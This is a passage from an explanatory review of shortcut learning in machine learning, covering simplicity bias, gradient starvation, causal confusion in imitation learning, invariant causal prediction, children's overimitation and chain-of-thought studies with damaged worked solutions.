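| Updates | Contribution of damage | Contribution of payment | Score for the correct decision on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.16 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
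| 10 | 1.97 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 4.35 | 0.71 | 3.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.68 | 0.69 | 5.99 |

After the first update, the model is fairly confident on the ordinary requests, so most of the error comes from the exceptions, which it gets wrong. These lower the weight on payment and raise the weight on damage. The weight on payment settles near 0.35, where the two groups' effects on it cancel out, but the weight on damage keeps growing, so payment's *relative* weight falls towards zero.

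Training length matters only if the file contains exceptions to the shortcut. Without any, more updates make the model more confident in the same mixture of features. In one calculation, the model gets the exceptions right after four updates when they make up 20% of the file, but needs about 140 when they make up 1%. An engineer who stops early could therefore end up with a model that relies on the shortcut, even though the data contained enough information to avoid it.

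Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved a general result that applies to both files in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). When some weighting of the features classifies every training example correctly, logistic regression moves towards the *maximum-margin* solution, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. That solution has weights in the ratio 1 to 2 for the first file and uses damage alone for the second. Logistic regression approaches it very slowly, at a rate of 1/log t after t updates (*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, 2018). In the table, going from 100 to 1,000 updates lowers the weight on payment from 8% to 5% of the weight on damage.

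A larger model may keep using a shortcut despite exceptions, because it can memorise the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on data with a perfectly reliable feature and an imperfect shortcut. Even when the training loss had fallen to around one billionth, a model still used the shortcut wherever it worked and overfitted the remaining examples. The researchers attribute this to the preference for a maximum margin, the same preference that stops the model with two features from relying on the shortcut.

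Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, help explain the difference. They compare the size of the weights on the other features needed to fit the exceptions alone with the size needed to fit the whole dataset. If the exceptions need much smaller weights, the maximum-margin solution keeps a substantial weight on the shortcut. In the refund example, fitting the exceptions takes the same weight on damage as fitting the whole dataset, so the shortcut fades. A large network can often fit a few exceptions with small weights by using their individual quirks. A few conflict cases, repeated many times, may therefore have less effect than the table suggests.

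### Simple features

In the refund example, payment has an advantage because it is larger. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied a different advantage, needing a simpler rule. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as possible using that feature. For a single number such as price, each piece is a cut-off. "Approve if the price is above £20" needs one cut-off, while "Approve below £10, from £20 to £30 and above £40, otherwise refuse" needs four.

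In one dataset, each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label. One feature could separate the labels with a single cut, while the other 49 needed four cuts each. After training, the researchers shuffled the simple feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label, and the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

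Another experiment used pictures of a handwritten digit above a vehicle, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures entirely by the digit. One of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the networks relied on the digit.

In a further test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the complex ones could predict all of them. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. Without the simple feature in the data, the same networks reached 100%. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98% to nearly 100%, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new examples. The model that Puli and colleagues describe behaved similarly.

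Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used artificial datasets like these, in which features are easy to define, because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is unclear how anyone would count the cuts needed to detect sarcasm or a false statement.

### Starved of error

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, propose a mechanism that closely resembles blocking. Classification networks usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. As in logistic regression, the error signal from an example shrinks as p approaches 1. Once a quickly learned feature has made the network confident, the example provides almost no signal for learning other features. An earlier paper, *On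 the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), coined the term *gradient starvation* for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation through the trained network's total response to each feature. If s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂* is the final response to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

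Strengthening one feature can make a network learn less of another. This has been proved for two coupled features of unequal strength, in an idealised network whose output is a linear function of its weights.

A small experiment shows how abruptly the effect can appear. The researchers trained a network on points in two interlocking crescents, where the best boundary is a curve that uses both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training didn't help, and neither did several standard methods for preventing overfitting. This matches the refund file without exceptions, which also leaves no error to correct.

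In a second experiment, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the images, so shape could predict at most 75% of the labels. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% in the test. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test labels right. Adding a penalty for large output scores, which stops the network from becoming too confident, raised this to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% that a network trained on grey digits achieved.

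The penalised network still learned colour, as the ordinary one did, since both scored 9.4% when the test images contained only colour. But the penalised network made less confident predictions from colour and had also learned shape, so shape could outweigh colour. The result supports the mechanism, but the researchers note that they tuned the methods with access to the test data, which practitioners would not normally have. Colour was also the better predictor in training, so starvation is only part of the reason the ordinary network relied on it.

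### Availability and predictivity

A feature can win because it predicts the label better or because it is easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies the two separately. A feature's *predictivity* is the probability that it indicates the right label. Its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it, which the researchers raised by enlarging the feature or lowered by passing it through layers of random transformations.

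They then compared each network's reliance on the more available feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier. The excess reliance is the network's *shortcut bias*. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

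The pattern also held for images. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a standard network relied more on the colour of the larger shape. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

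Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for an idealised network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in units of the feature's spread. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. Taken literally, the rule implies that the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as large as the other.

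Purely linear models showed little bias in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the refund example, but the data differ. If no weighting of the features classifies every case correctly, logistic regression has a single best solution, and doubling a feature's size just halves its weight. The larger feature keeps its advantage if damage and payment both always predict the right answer, because then there is no single best solution.

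Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses its own measure of availability and finds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises. The measure can miss a second shortcut if the network learns it later than the first.

### What pretraining adds

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model already represents many features of text. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether the ease of extracting a feature from these representations predicts which feature the model will use.

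They measured how easily a feature could be extracted by its *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who has the model's representations. In practice, they trained a classifier to detect the feature, using more and more examples. If it became accurate after only a few examples, the description was short.

They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The incidental feature was always the presence of a 2, and they varied the decisive feature. When the decisive feature was the presence of a 1, the network learned it perfectly even though exceptions made up only 0.1% of the training data. When the decisive feature was whether the first number equalled the last, which is over a thousand times harder to extract by this measure, the network failed even when exceptions made up a large share of the data.

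The pretrained models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the decisive feature was subject-verb agreement, but grammatical sentences also tended to be longer, so length was a rival feature. The experiments covered 20 such pairs of features, with the two features disagreeing in 0% to 50% of the training examples. The easier the decisive feature was to extract relative to its rival, the fewer of these exceptions a model needed to reach near-perfect performance. The rank correlation between relative ease and exceptions needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the decisive feature was the easier one, models learned it even from training data with no exceptions.

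BERT and T5 could learn all 20 decisive features when there was no rival feature. A model with pretrained vectors for individual words but no pretraining on whole sentences learned only 11. Pretraining therefore seems to make some features learnable from a small dataset and to reduce the number of exceptions a model needs to see before it prefers them. That may be why GPT-3 followed sentiment more readily than punctuation.

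The evidence is correlational, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature.

### Distraction in larger models

In-context learning does not change weights, so gradient starvation can affect it only through earlier training. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose a separate theory of how models learn from prompts. They analyse one simplified attention layer, the type of layer that language models use to combine information from different places in the text. The layer learns to predict numbers from examples, and the researchers limit how many directions of variation in the input it can use.

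A small layer does best by keeping the directions in which inputs vary most. A larger one covers these and also the minor ones. If the answers depend only on directions that the small layer already covers, the larger layer's additional error is roughly

$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\,\big(S + \sigma^2\big),$$

where r and r′ are the numbers of directions that the small and large layers cover, M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the variance of the correct answers and σ² is the variance of the noise in the examples' labels. In a short prompt, each additional feature may line up with the answers by accident. With four directions against twelve, 16 examples, S = 1 and no label noise, the additional error is 0.5, half the variance of the answers. With 160 examples, it falls to 0.05. But if the answers depend on one of the minor directions, the small layer misses it and the larger one can do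 better.

Shi and colleagues tested Llama models with up to 70 billion weights and found that flipped labels lowered accuracy more in the larger models. That fits the theory, but a model that learns the flipped rule correctly would produce the same result.

Their other, more specific test added an irrelevant sentence from a set of maths problems to film reviews and measured the attention between each label and each sentence. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion version attended to both. The test compares only two models, and attention in the final layer does not show that the irrelevant sentence affected the answer. The theory also equates important features with those that vary most, but these need not be the decisive ones. For example, if damage is rare and customers mention it in half a line, a model that keeps only the directions of greatest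 variation could lose that information.

### Where the accounts disagree

Making a feature more prominent without changing the shape of the rule is one way to separate the accounts. This should shift the preference under the availability account, but would have no effect if only the number of cuts mattered. Hermann and colleagues' experiments favour availability, since both of their features needed just one cut. In the feature-strength study, greater prominence could reverse near-ties but not strong preferences. In logistic regression, four copies of a feature have the same effect as one copy of twice the size, which may be why features that recur throughout a passage, such as leetspeak, did so well in that study.

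The accounts also differ on what happens to the losing feature. Under gradient starvation, the network never properly learns it, and the networks that Shah and colleagues trained from scratch ignored the complex features completely. But a pretrained model may already represent the losing feature. BERT could tell subjects from objects but relied on shared words, and a 27-billion-weight Qwen model used lying as a feature once the prompt named it. In language models, then, the competition may affect which features the model uses more than which it learns, much as Miller hypothesized about animals.

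None of the accounts readily explains why reversing the pairing of confidence and mood changed the winner in the feature-strength study. Gradient starvation at least allows features to interact, but the theorem for two features does not identify which pairs should behave this way.

The predictions about model size conflict too. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, greater depth increased the bias towards available features, and Shi and colleagues predict that larger models should be more distractible in short prompts. But more capable pretrained models might extract subtle decisive features more easily, which should help them. Among OPT models, size showed no consistent effect in either the length experiments or those with planted cues.

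A more decisive experiment would be to change how easily a model can extract a feature, fine-tune the model on the same ambiguous examples, and check whether it then relies on a different feature. Lovering and colleagues suggested changing how easily the feature is extracted by first training the model on an intermediate task, but nobody seems to have published a test of this idea on a language model from 2025 or 2026.

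## Can a learner find the decisive feature by watching alone?

A trainee who has only the clerk's old decisions cannot tell whether refunds depend on damage or on card payment. If the trainee can question the clerk, it may be enough to take one request for a damaged item bought by card, change the payment to cash and ask for a decision. Changing a feature on purpose is called an *intervention*, and it can give a different answer from watching requests that happen to have that feature.

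Pearl's notation for causation distinguishes these. P(approve | cash) is the share of approvals among customers who paid cash. P(approve | do(cash)) is the share that would be approved if someone switched every request to cash and changed nothing else. In the file, P(approve | cash) is 0 whichever rule is correct, because every cash request was for an undamaged item. But if half of all requests are for damaged items, P(approve | do(cash)) is 0.5 under the damage rule and 0 under the card rule.

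Conflict cases in the file could also settle the question, but only if nothing else changes along with payment. Suppose the few customers who paid cash and returned damaged goods were all regulars, and the clerk approves every return from a regular. Those approvals would look like evidence for the damage rule even if the clerk never considered damage. A trainee who changes the payment on the form avoids this problem because the customer stays the same.

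### Children who copy needless actions

Children face a version of this problem when they watch an adult open an unfamiliar box. The adult might tap the lid, slide a bolt and pull a door, and the child sees a prize come out without knowing which action released it. Psychologists call it *overimitation* when the child copies the unnecessary actions too.

*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes a well-known 2005 comparison by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, in which chimpanzees who had information about how the actions worked went straight for the goal, while children aged three to four copied necessary and unnecessary actions alike. The children's inexperience with boxes is unlikely to be the whole reason, because adults copy needless tool actions even more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant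 Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

Yet even infants can be selective about what they copy. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* recounts a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light panel with her forehead. When her hands were resting on the table, the infants used their foreheads too. When she had wrapped a cloth around herself, covering her hands, as if she were cold, they used their hands. One interpretation is that the infants asked why she had used her forehead. The cloth explained her choice, and their own hands were free, so the forehead was incidental. Without the cloth, her choice had no such explanation, so the forehead might matter. On this reading, the infants assumed that the woman acted sensibly, and so learned more from watching than that the action turned on the light.

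Psychologists disagree about why older children copy so much. Some think children mistake the needless actions for causes. Derek Lyons and his co-authors argued for this in 2007, after finding that children went on copying needless actions even when told to leave out anything silly. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites more support for this view. Children copied a needless action less when the adult used a different tool for it than for the useful action. If the same tool does both, children may think the needless action is useful too. Other psychologists think children know the action does nothing and copy it for social reasons, such as fitting in.

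Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, tested whether copying requires an audience. They disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had a confederate, posing as a visitor, open it with some needless actions. Nobody was teaching or pressuring the onlookers, who did not know they were in an experiment. Most children and most adults still copied every needless action. This counts against explanations that depend on pleasing a demonstrator, though a general habit of doing as others do could still play a part. Neither kind of reasoning seems to fit some other cases well. *The direct perception hypothesis*, which argues that researchers have overrated the role of inference in imitation, mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times.

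Copying everything may be a sensible strategy for someone who can't run tests. If an action takes two seconds and leaving out a necessary one wastes a minute, copying it saves time on average whenever it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being necessary.

### Braking because the brake light is on

Copying every action works for the child because the child can reproduce the needless actions along with the necessary ones. It fails when the learner's own behaviour causes the incidental feature.

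*Imitation learning* trains a policy, a program that chooses actions, to reproduce what an expert did in each situation. The standard example of how this can go wrong comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A policy learns to drive from pictures that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so it can't prompt the policy to start braking. A policy trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered has to rely on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives well, which shows that the extra information made the first policy worse.

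Ordinary testing would miss this. Suppose a recording has 200 frames and the expert brakes once, for 20 frames in a row. A policy that repeats the action from the previous frame is wrong in only two frames, when the braking starts and when it stops, so it matches the expert in 99% of frames. But when the policy controls the car, it never brakes, because it starts off not braking and keeps repeating that action.

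De Haan and his co-authors looked for the effect in five standard control tasks, including the video game Pong. They added the previous action to the policy's input, for instance as a small digit in a corner of the screen. Policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy given the digit predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the policy without it, but played worse.

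They also reprint results by Wang and co-authors from a realistic driving game with no planted cue. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had more collisions, though these varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own. The path is useful to a driver, but it also reveals what the driver has just been doing.

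### Asking the expert, or trying it out

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. They first train one network, hiding a random selection of its inputs each time and including a list of the hidden ones as an extra input. The trained network contains a policy for every possible selection, or about a billion policies for the 30 inputs they used in Pong. They can't tell from the recordings which of these policies is right, so the second step is to intervene.

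One way is to let some of the policies act and record the total reward each one earns. A simple linear model then estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so the learner doesn't have to try all billion policies. The other way is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. The learner finds these conflict cases itself.

On two of the simpler tasks, both methods identified the true causes and left out the previous action. Trying out policies took tens of runs. DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner gets into, needed hundreds of questions on one task and tens of thousands on the other to earn similar rewards. In Pong, the trial runs led the learner to keep the ball and paddles and discard the digit. Asking the expert did not help in the video games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect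 guide to scoring points.

The method also needs inputs that separate the features. When the researchers mixed the inputs of one task together, so that each number combined all of them, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the method only on cues they had planted and left realistic driving for later work.

Later methods need less access to the expert, but they still rely on more than the recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) can use recordings as its only data because its designers already know that the previous action is the misleading feature. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state, such as a simulated cart's initial position, and uses the results to mask confusing inputs. According to *What Matters, When?* (2026), robot policies that learn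 from camera images are still vulnerable to misleading correlations.

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that programs learning a goal from people's preferences between pairs of robot movements learned the wrong goal even with many comparisons.

### Comparing several settings

Sometimes features vary across settings without the learner intervening. For example, a shop's customers may pay mostly by card in one town and mostly in cash in another, and a trainee with files from both branches can look for a rule that works in each.

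Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a statistical method. They assume that there is a set S\* of features that determines the outcome Y in the same way in every setting e:

$$Y^e = g\big(X^e_{S^*},\, \varepsilon^e\big).$$

The function g is the same everywhere, and so is the distribution of the noise ε, which must be independent of the features in S\*. The features themselves may vary between settings in any way. The method tests every possible set of features, keeps those whose relation to the outcome appears stable, and returns only the features that all the surviving sets share:

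$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

Take two branches where the clerk approves 90% of requests for damaged items and 10% of the rest, whatever the method of payment. In the first branch, half of the items are damaged, and 90% of customers with damaged items pay by card, against 10% of the others. In the second, 20% of the items are damaged, and half of all customers pay by card regardless. The approval rates are then:

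| Features considered | First branch | Second branch | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% overall | 26% overall | No |
| Payment | Card 82%, cash 18% | Card 26%, cash 26% | No |
| Damage | Damaged 90%, undamaged 10% | Damaged 90%, undamaged 10% | Yes |
| Damage and payment | Damaged 90%, undamaged 10%, for either payment | Damaged 90%, undamaged 10%, for either payment | Yes |

Two sets remain, and damage is the only feature they share, so the method returns damage. This doesn't require any information about what differed between the branches or why.

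The method is deliberately cautious. If half of the items were damaged in both branches, the overall approval rate would be 50% in both, so the empty set would also pass the test. The method would then return nothing, even though payment alone had failed. Given a file from only one branch, it in principle always returns nothing, because every relation is trivially stable when there is only one setting.

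This caution provides a guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α, every feature the method returns belongs to S\*. This is because S\* itself survives with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, any feature shared by all the surviving sets must be in S\*.

A learner can be sure of finding *all* the causes only if the settings differ enough. For linear models with normally distributed noise, intervening separately on every feature is enough, provided each intervention shifts its feature. In some structures, a single intervention on the right feature is enough. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features already give about a million sets to test.

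The guarantee depends on the assumption that no setting changes the outcome directly. If the manager of the second branch tells the clerk to be generous, approval rates for damaged items will differ between the branches, and the damage rule will fail the test even though it is correct. Peters and colleagues argue that in such cases the method usually returns too few features rather than wrong ones. The main results also assume that there are no unrecorded causes, and the extension that allows some of them is much harder to compute. A published comment, *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), adds that analysts can rarely check the output of such methods on the data at hand.

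A trainee with only one file can still split it into settings, for example by the month in which each request arrived. The guarantee holds as long as the split does not depend on the clerk's decisions or anything that follows from them. But splitting cannot create variation. If every damaged item in every month was bought by card, the damage rule and the card rule remain equally stable.

### Learning to experiment from a record

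A record can also contain someone else's interventions. If the file included an earlier trainee's trial requests, with one detail changed each time, the new trainee could learn both the results and how to run such trials.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether a network can learn this skill by imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, some of which affected others, and the connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The network was trained only to predict the expert's actions.

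D never affected E in training, even indirectly, but in the test it was the main influence on E, which the network had to raise. The network first repeated the expert's experiments, then used what they revealed, and got close to the best possible reward. It also matched the expert's choices better than several simpler strategies did, such as going by correlations. The network did much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with watching alone in both training and testing. The skill carried over well when the training recordings covered 1,277 patterns of connections, but poorly when they covered 195.

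This is consistent with the limit on what can be learned by watching, because the network still had to intervene to find out what affected E. From the recordings, it had learned a procedure that works for many sets of connections, including ones it had never seen.

Language models learn from text that contains many accounts of experiments, from scientific papers to descriptions of someone fixing a program. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tried a similar test on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In their game, the player sees three identical objects and changes one of them, say by turning a white square pink. If choosing the odd one out earns a reward, colour is the property that counts in this round. The player also tries shape and texture. At the end, the player sees three new objects, one with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with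 a unique texture, and has to choose the one that is unique in the property that counts.

The prompt contained four complete games, in which only two of the three properties mattered. In the test game, the third property mattered. Chinchilla could succeed at this if the example games included explanations ("The rewarding dimension must not be color") and a line of reasoning before the final choice, and if it wrote its own explanations and reasoning at the same points. Without this text, it failed on the new property, although it had some success with the two familiar ones. Explanations or reasoning alone helped somewhat, but the results were most reliable with both.

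The explanations may have helped by putting the result of each trial into words that the model could use later. The model also depended heavily on the form of the examples. In the main test, the expert always tried colour, shape and texture in that order. When the expert instead stopped as soon as it found the answer, the model did drastically worse if texture was the new property. In those examples, the expert never tested texture or failed more than once. The researchers had also chosen each prompt as the best of ten, using practice games with the two familiar properties. The result is better evidence that a 2022 model could extend a well-demonstrated procedure than that it would experiment unprompted.

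### Training a model to discount a feature

A model that can neither intervene nor compare settings might still have learned in earlier training not to rely on certain correlations. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this. It had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after seeing up to 512 labelled pictures. In 90% of those pictures, the background matched the bird (water for waterbirds, land for landbirds).

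The obvious approach, training the network on many such sequences to predict the label of each next picture, failed in two ways. The network memorised what waterbirds look like and ignored the examples, so it did no better with 512 examples than with four. The background was also as informative for the pictures the network had to label as for the examples, so training did not discourage the network from using it.

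To keep the network from memorising, the researchers shuffled the 768 numbers that represented each picture. They used the same order throughout a sequence and a new order for the next one, so the network had to work out from the examples which numbers mattered. To discourage it from using the background, they kept the correlation in the examples but gave the wrong background to half of the *queries* (the pictures the network had to label) for each kind of bird. A network that relied on the background would get only half of the queries right. They put a query after every example and kept it from affecting the rest of the sequence, which gave the network hundreds of queries to learn from in each sequence.

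They repeated this for other data, including photographs in which hair colour was correlated with sex, and the MultiNLI sentence pairs, with negation as the cue. They also made a harder version of the bird task by adding a strong background signal to the numbers. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 examples, in per cent:

| Method | Birds | Birds, strong background signal | Blond hair | MultiNLI |
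|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, correlated queries | 92.6 | 77.5 | 26.0 | 87.5 |
| Shuffled, balanced queries | 92.0 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary classifier | 88.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 87.6 |
| Classifier trained to protect the worst group | 91.1 | 86.9 | 61.5 | 87.2 |

Balanced queries helped a great deal where the cue was strong. They made no difference on the original bird pictures, where the representation already favoured the bird over the background, and almost none on the sentence pairs.

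The examples and the queries act like two settings in which only the relation between bird and label is stable. But to construct the second setting, the researchers needed to know the background of every training picture. The network learned that background was incidental from their choice of queries, rather than discovering it on its own.

What it learned was also narrow. The network trained on the original birds handled new classification tasks that had no misleading cue, with 99.7% accuracy on pairs of bird species. On the version with the strong background signal, it got every picture right when the background matched the bird and every other picture wrong. When the researchers gave it examples labelled by background, making background the decisive feature, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%. They suspect it had learned to ignore this particular background information, whatever the examples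 showed.

They then trained a new network on many tasks, each using a pair of animal or plant categories, and gave every task its own misleading cue by copying some of the numbers for one category into a few pictures of the other. The network reached about 99% accuracy on the exceptions in categories it had never seen, and it did as well on the original birds as a network trained on them. On the birds with the strong background signal, its worst-group accuracy with 256 examples was 2.3%, compared with 78.6% for the classifier trained to protect the worst group. When the researchers increased the added signal gradually, the network performed well until the signal was about 40% as large as the picture's own numbers. It may have learned to discount cues that affect only some of the numbers, as the copied ones did, and been unable to handle one that shifted all of them at once.

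## Do models follow the reasoning in worked solutions or only its form?

Chinchilla could identify which property mattered in an unfamiliar game only when its example games came with written explanations and reasoning. The model might learn a method from this text and apply it to the new game. Or it might learn only to write a few relevant lines before answering, and use a method it already knew from earlier training.

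Researchers test this by damaging one part of the worked solutions and measuring how far accuracy falls. The first such studies, in 2022, used *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the user puts a few worked solutions in the prompt and the model writes out its own steps before answering.

### One solution and its damaged versions

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) used eight worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. The table shows shortened versions of the solution to one problem, in which Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35 between them. The last two columns give the percentage of new arithmetic problems that each model solved when all eight solutions were damaged in the same way.

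| Version | How many chocolates are left? | text-davinci-002 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 39 | 15.4 | 21.8 |
| Correct steps | They have 32 + 42 = 74. They eat 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 are left. | 48.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | Her sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more. They eat 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 are left. | 39.5 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | Leah has 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32. They have 74 − 35 = 39. They eat 35, so 42 are left. Answer: 39. | 35.8 | 65.8 |
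| Sentences out of order | They eat 32, so 42 are left. Leah has 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35. They have 74 − 35 = 39. | 25.8 | 63.9 |
| Unrelated words | Patricia's hair is 35 inches long and must reach 32 + 42 = 74, so it must grow 74 − 35 = 39. | 32.8 | 64.9 |
| Unrelated numbers | They have 19 + 31 = 50. They eat 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 are left. | 27.5 | 64.6 |
| Unrelated words and numbers | Patricia's hair is 29 inches long and must reach 19 + 31 = 50, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 11.0 | 64.5 |

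Text-davinci-002 solved 48.5% of the problems when the examples in its prompt had correct steps, 39.5% when the steps were invalid, and 15.4% when there were no steps. Wang and his co-authors stress that the model kept over 80% of its accuracy with invalid steps. Measured from the 15.4% baseline, though, invalid steps added 24.1 points and correct steps added 33.1, so invalid steps gave about 73% of the benefit. The gap between correct and invalid steps is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model solved 196 problems with only one of those two prompts, and 134 of them were solved with the correct steps.

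The model did not copy the bad reasoning. When it reached the right answer after seeing invalid solutions, its own steps were almost always valid. But it did copy irrelevance. After it saw solutions with unrelated words and numbers, 15 of the 20 answers that the researchers examined were about something other than the question, and topics such as cats and dogs kept recurring. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relevance and order of the steps matter much more than their validity.

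That comparison is slightly uneven because the invalid solution still ends with the right answer, 39, while the versions with unrelated numbers end with 21, so they have a wrong answer as well as irrelevant steps. The wrong answer may not be the main problem, though, since *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that errors in the intermediate steps of demonstrations do more harm than errors in the final answers.

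Google had already trained Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM, on worked solutions to the same kinds of task. Damaging the demonstrations never changed its accuracy by more than two points, yet it solved only 21.8% of the problems when the demonstrations gave answers alone. The prompt seems to have affected only whether the model wrote out steps. An improved version of text-davinci-002 fell in between. It lost three points with invalid steps but dropped from 54.5% to 16.2% when both the words and the numbers were unrelated to the question.

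Relevant, coherent steps are also associated with right answers in the solutions that models write themselves. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) found that, among maths solutions with at least one invalid step, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent were more than twice as likely to end in the right answer. This is a correlation, and easier problems might produce both better steps and more right answers.

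### A task where false steps did great harm

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) worked mainly with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and found a task on which the content of the steps mattered a great deal. It mattered much less on school arithmetic. Demonstrations with false equations such as "5 + 3 = 7" lowered the model's accuracy only from 27.4% to 24.4%, and replacing the numbers with Greek letters instead lowered it to 25.7%.

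Another task was to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line". A correct solution names the player's sport, then the sport that the activity belongs to, and answers "yes" if they match. When the researchers put a wrong sport in the solutions, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, which is below the 71.1% the model scored with no steps.

The false statement probably broke the link between the steps and the answer. If a solution says the player plays basketball and the activity belongs to soccer, then answers "yes", it contradicts the rule that a match means "yes". A false sum does less damage because the model can still add the numbers in a new problem. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model may even have been producing wrong answers systematically rather than guessing, since its 46% accuracy is slightly below chance.

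The form of the text mattered in their experiments too. The model's accuracy on arithmetic was 10.0% when the demonstrations contained only equations, no better than with answers alone. It reached 21.5% when they contained words but no equations. The words apparently helped the model turn a question into the right equation. For example, the model with equation-only demonstrations added 5, 2 and 10 when asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds had in total.

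### Training on damaged solutions

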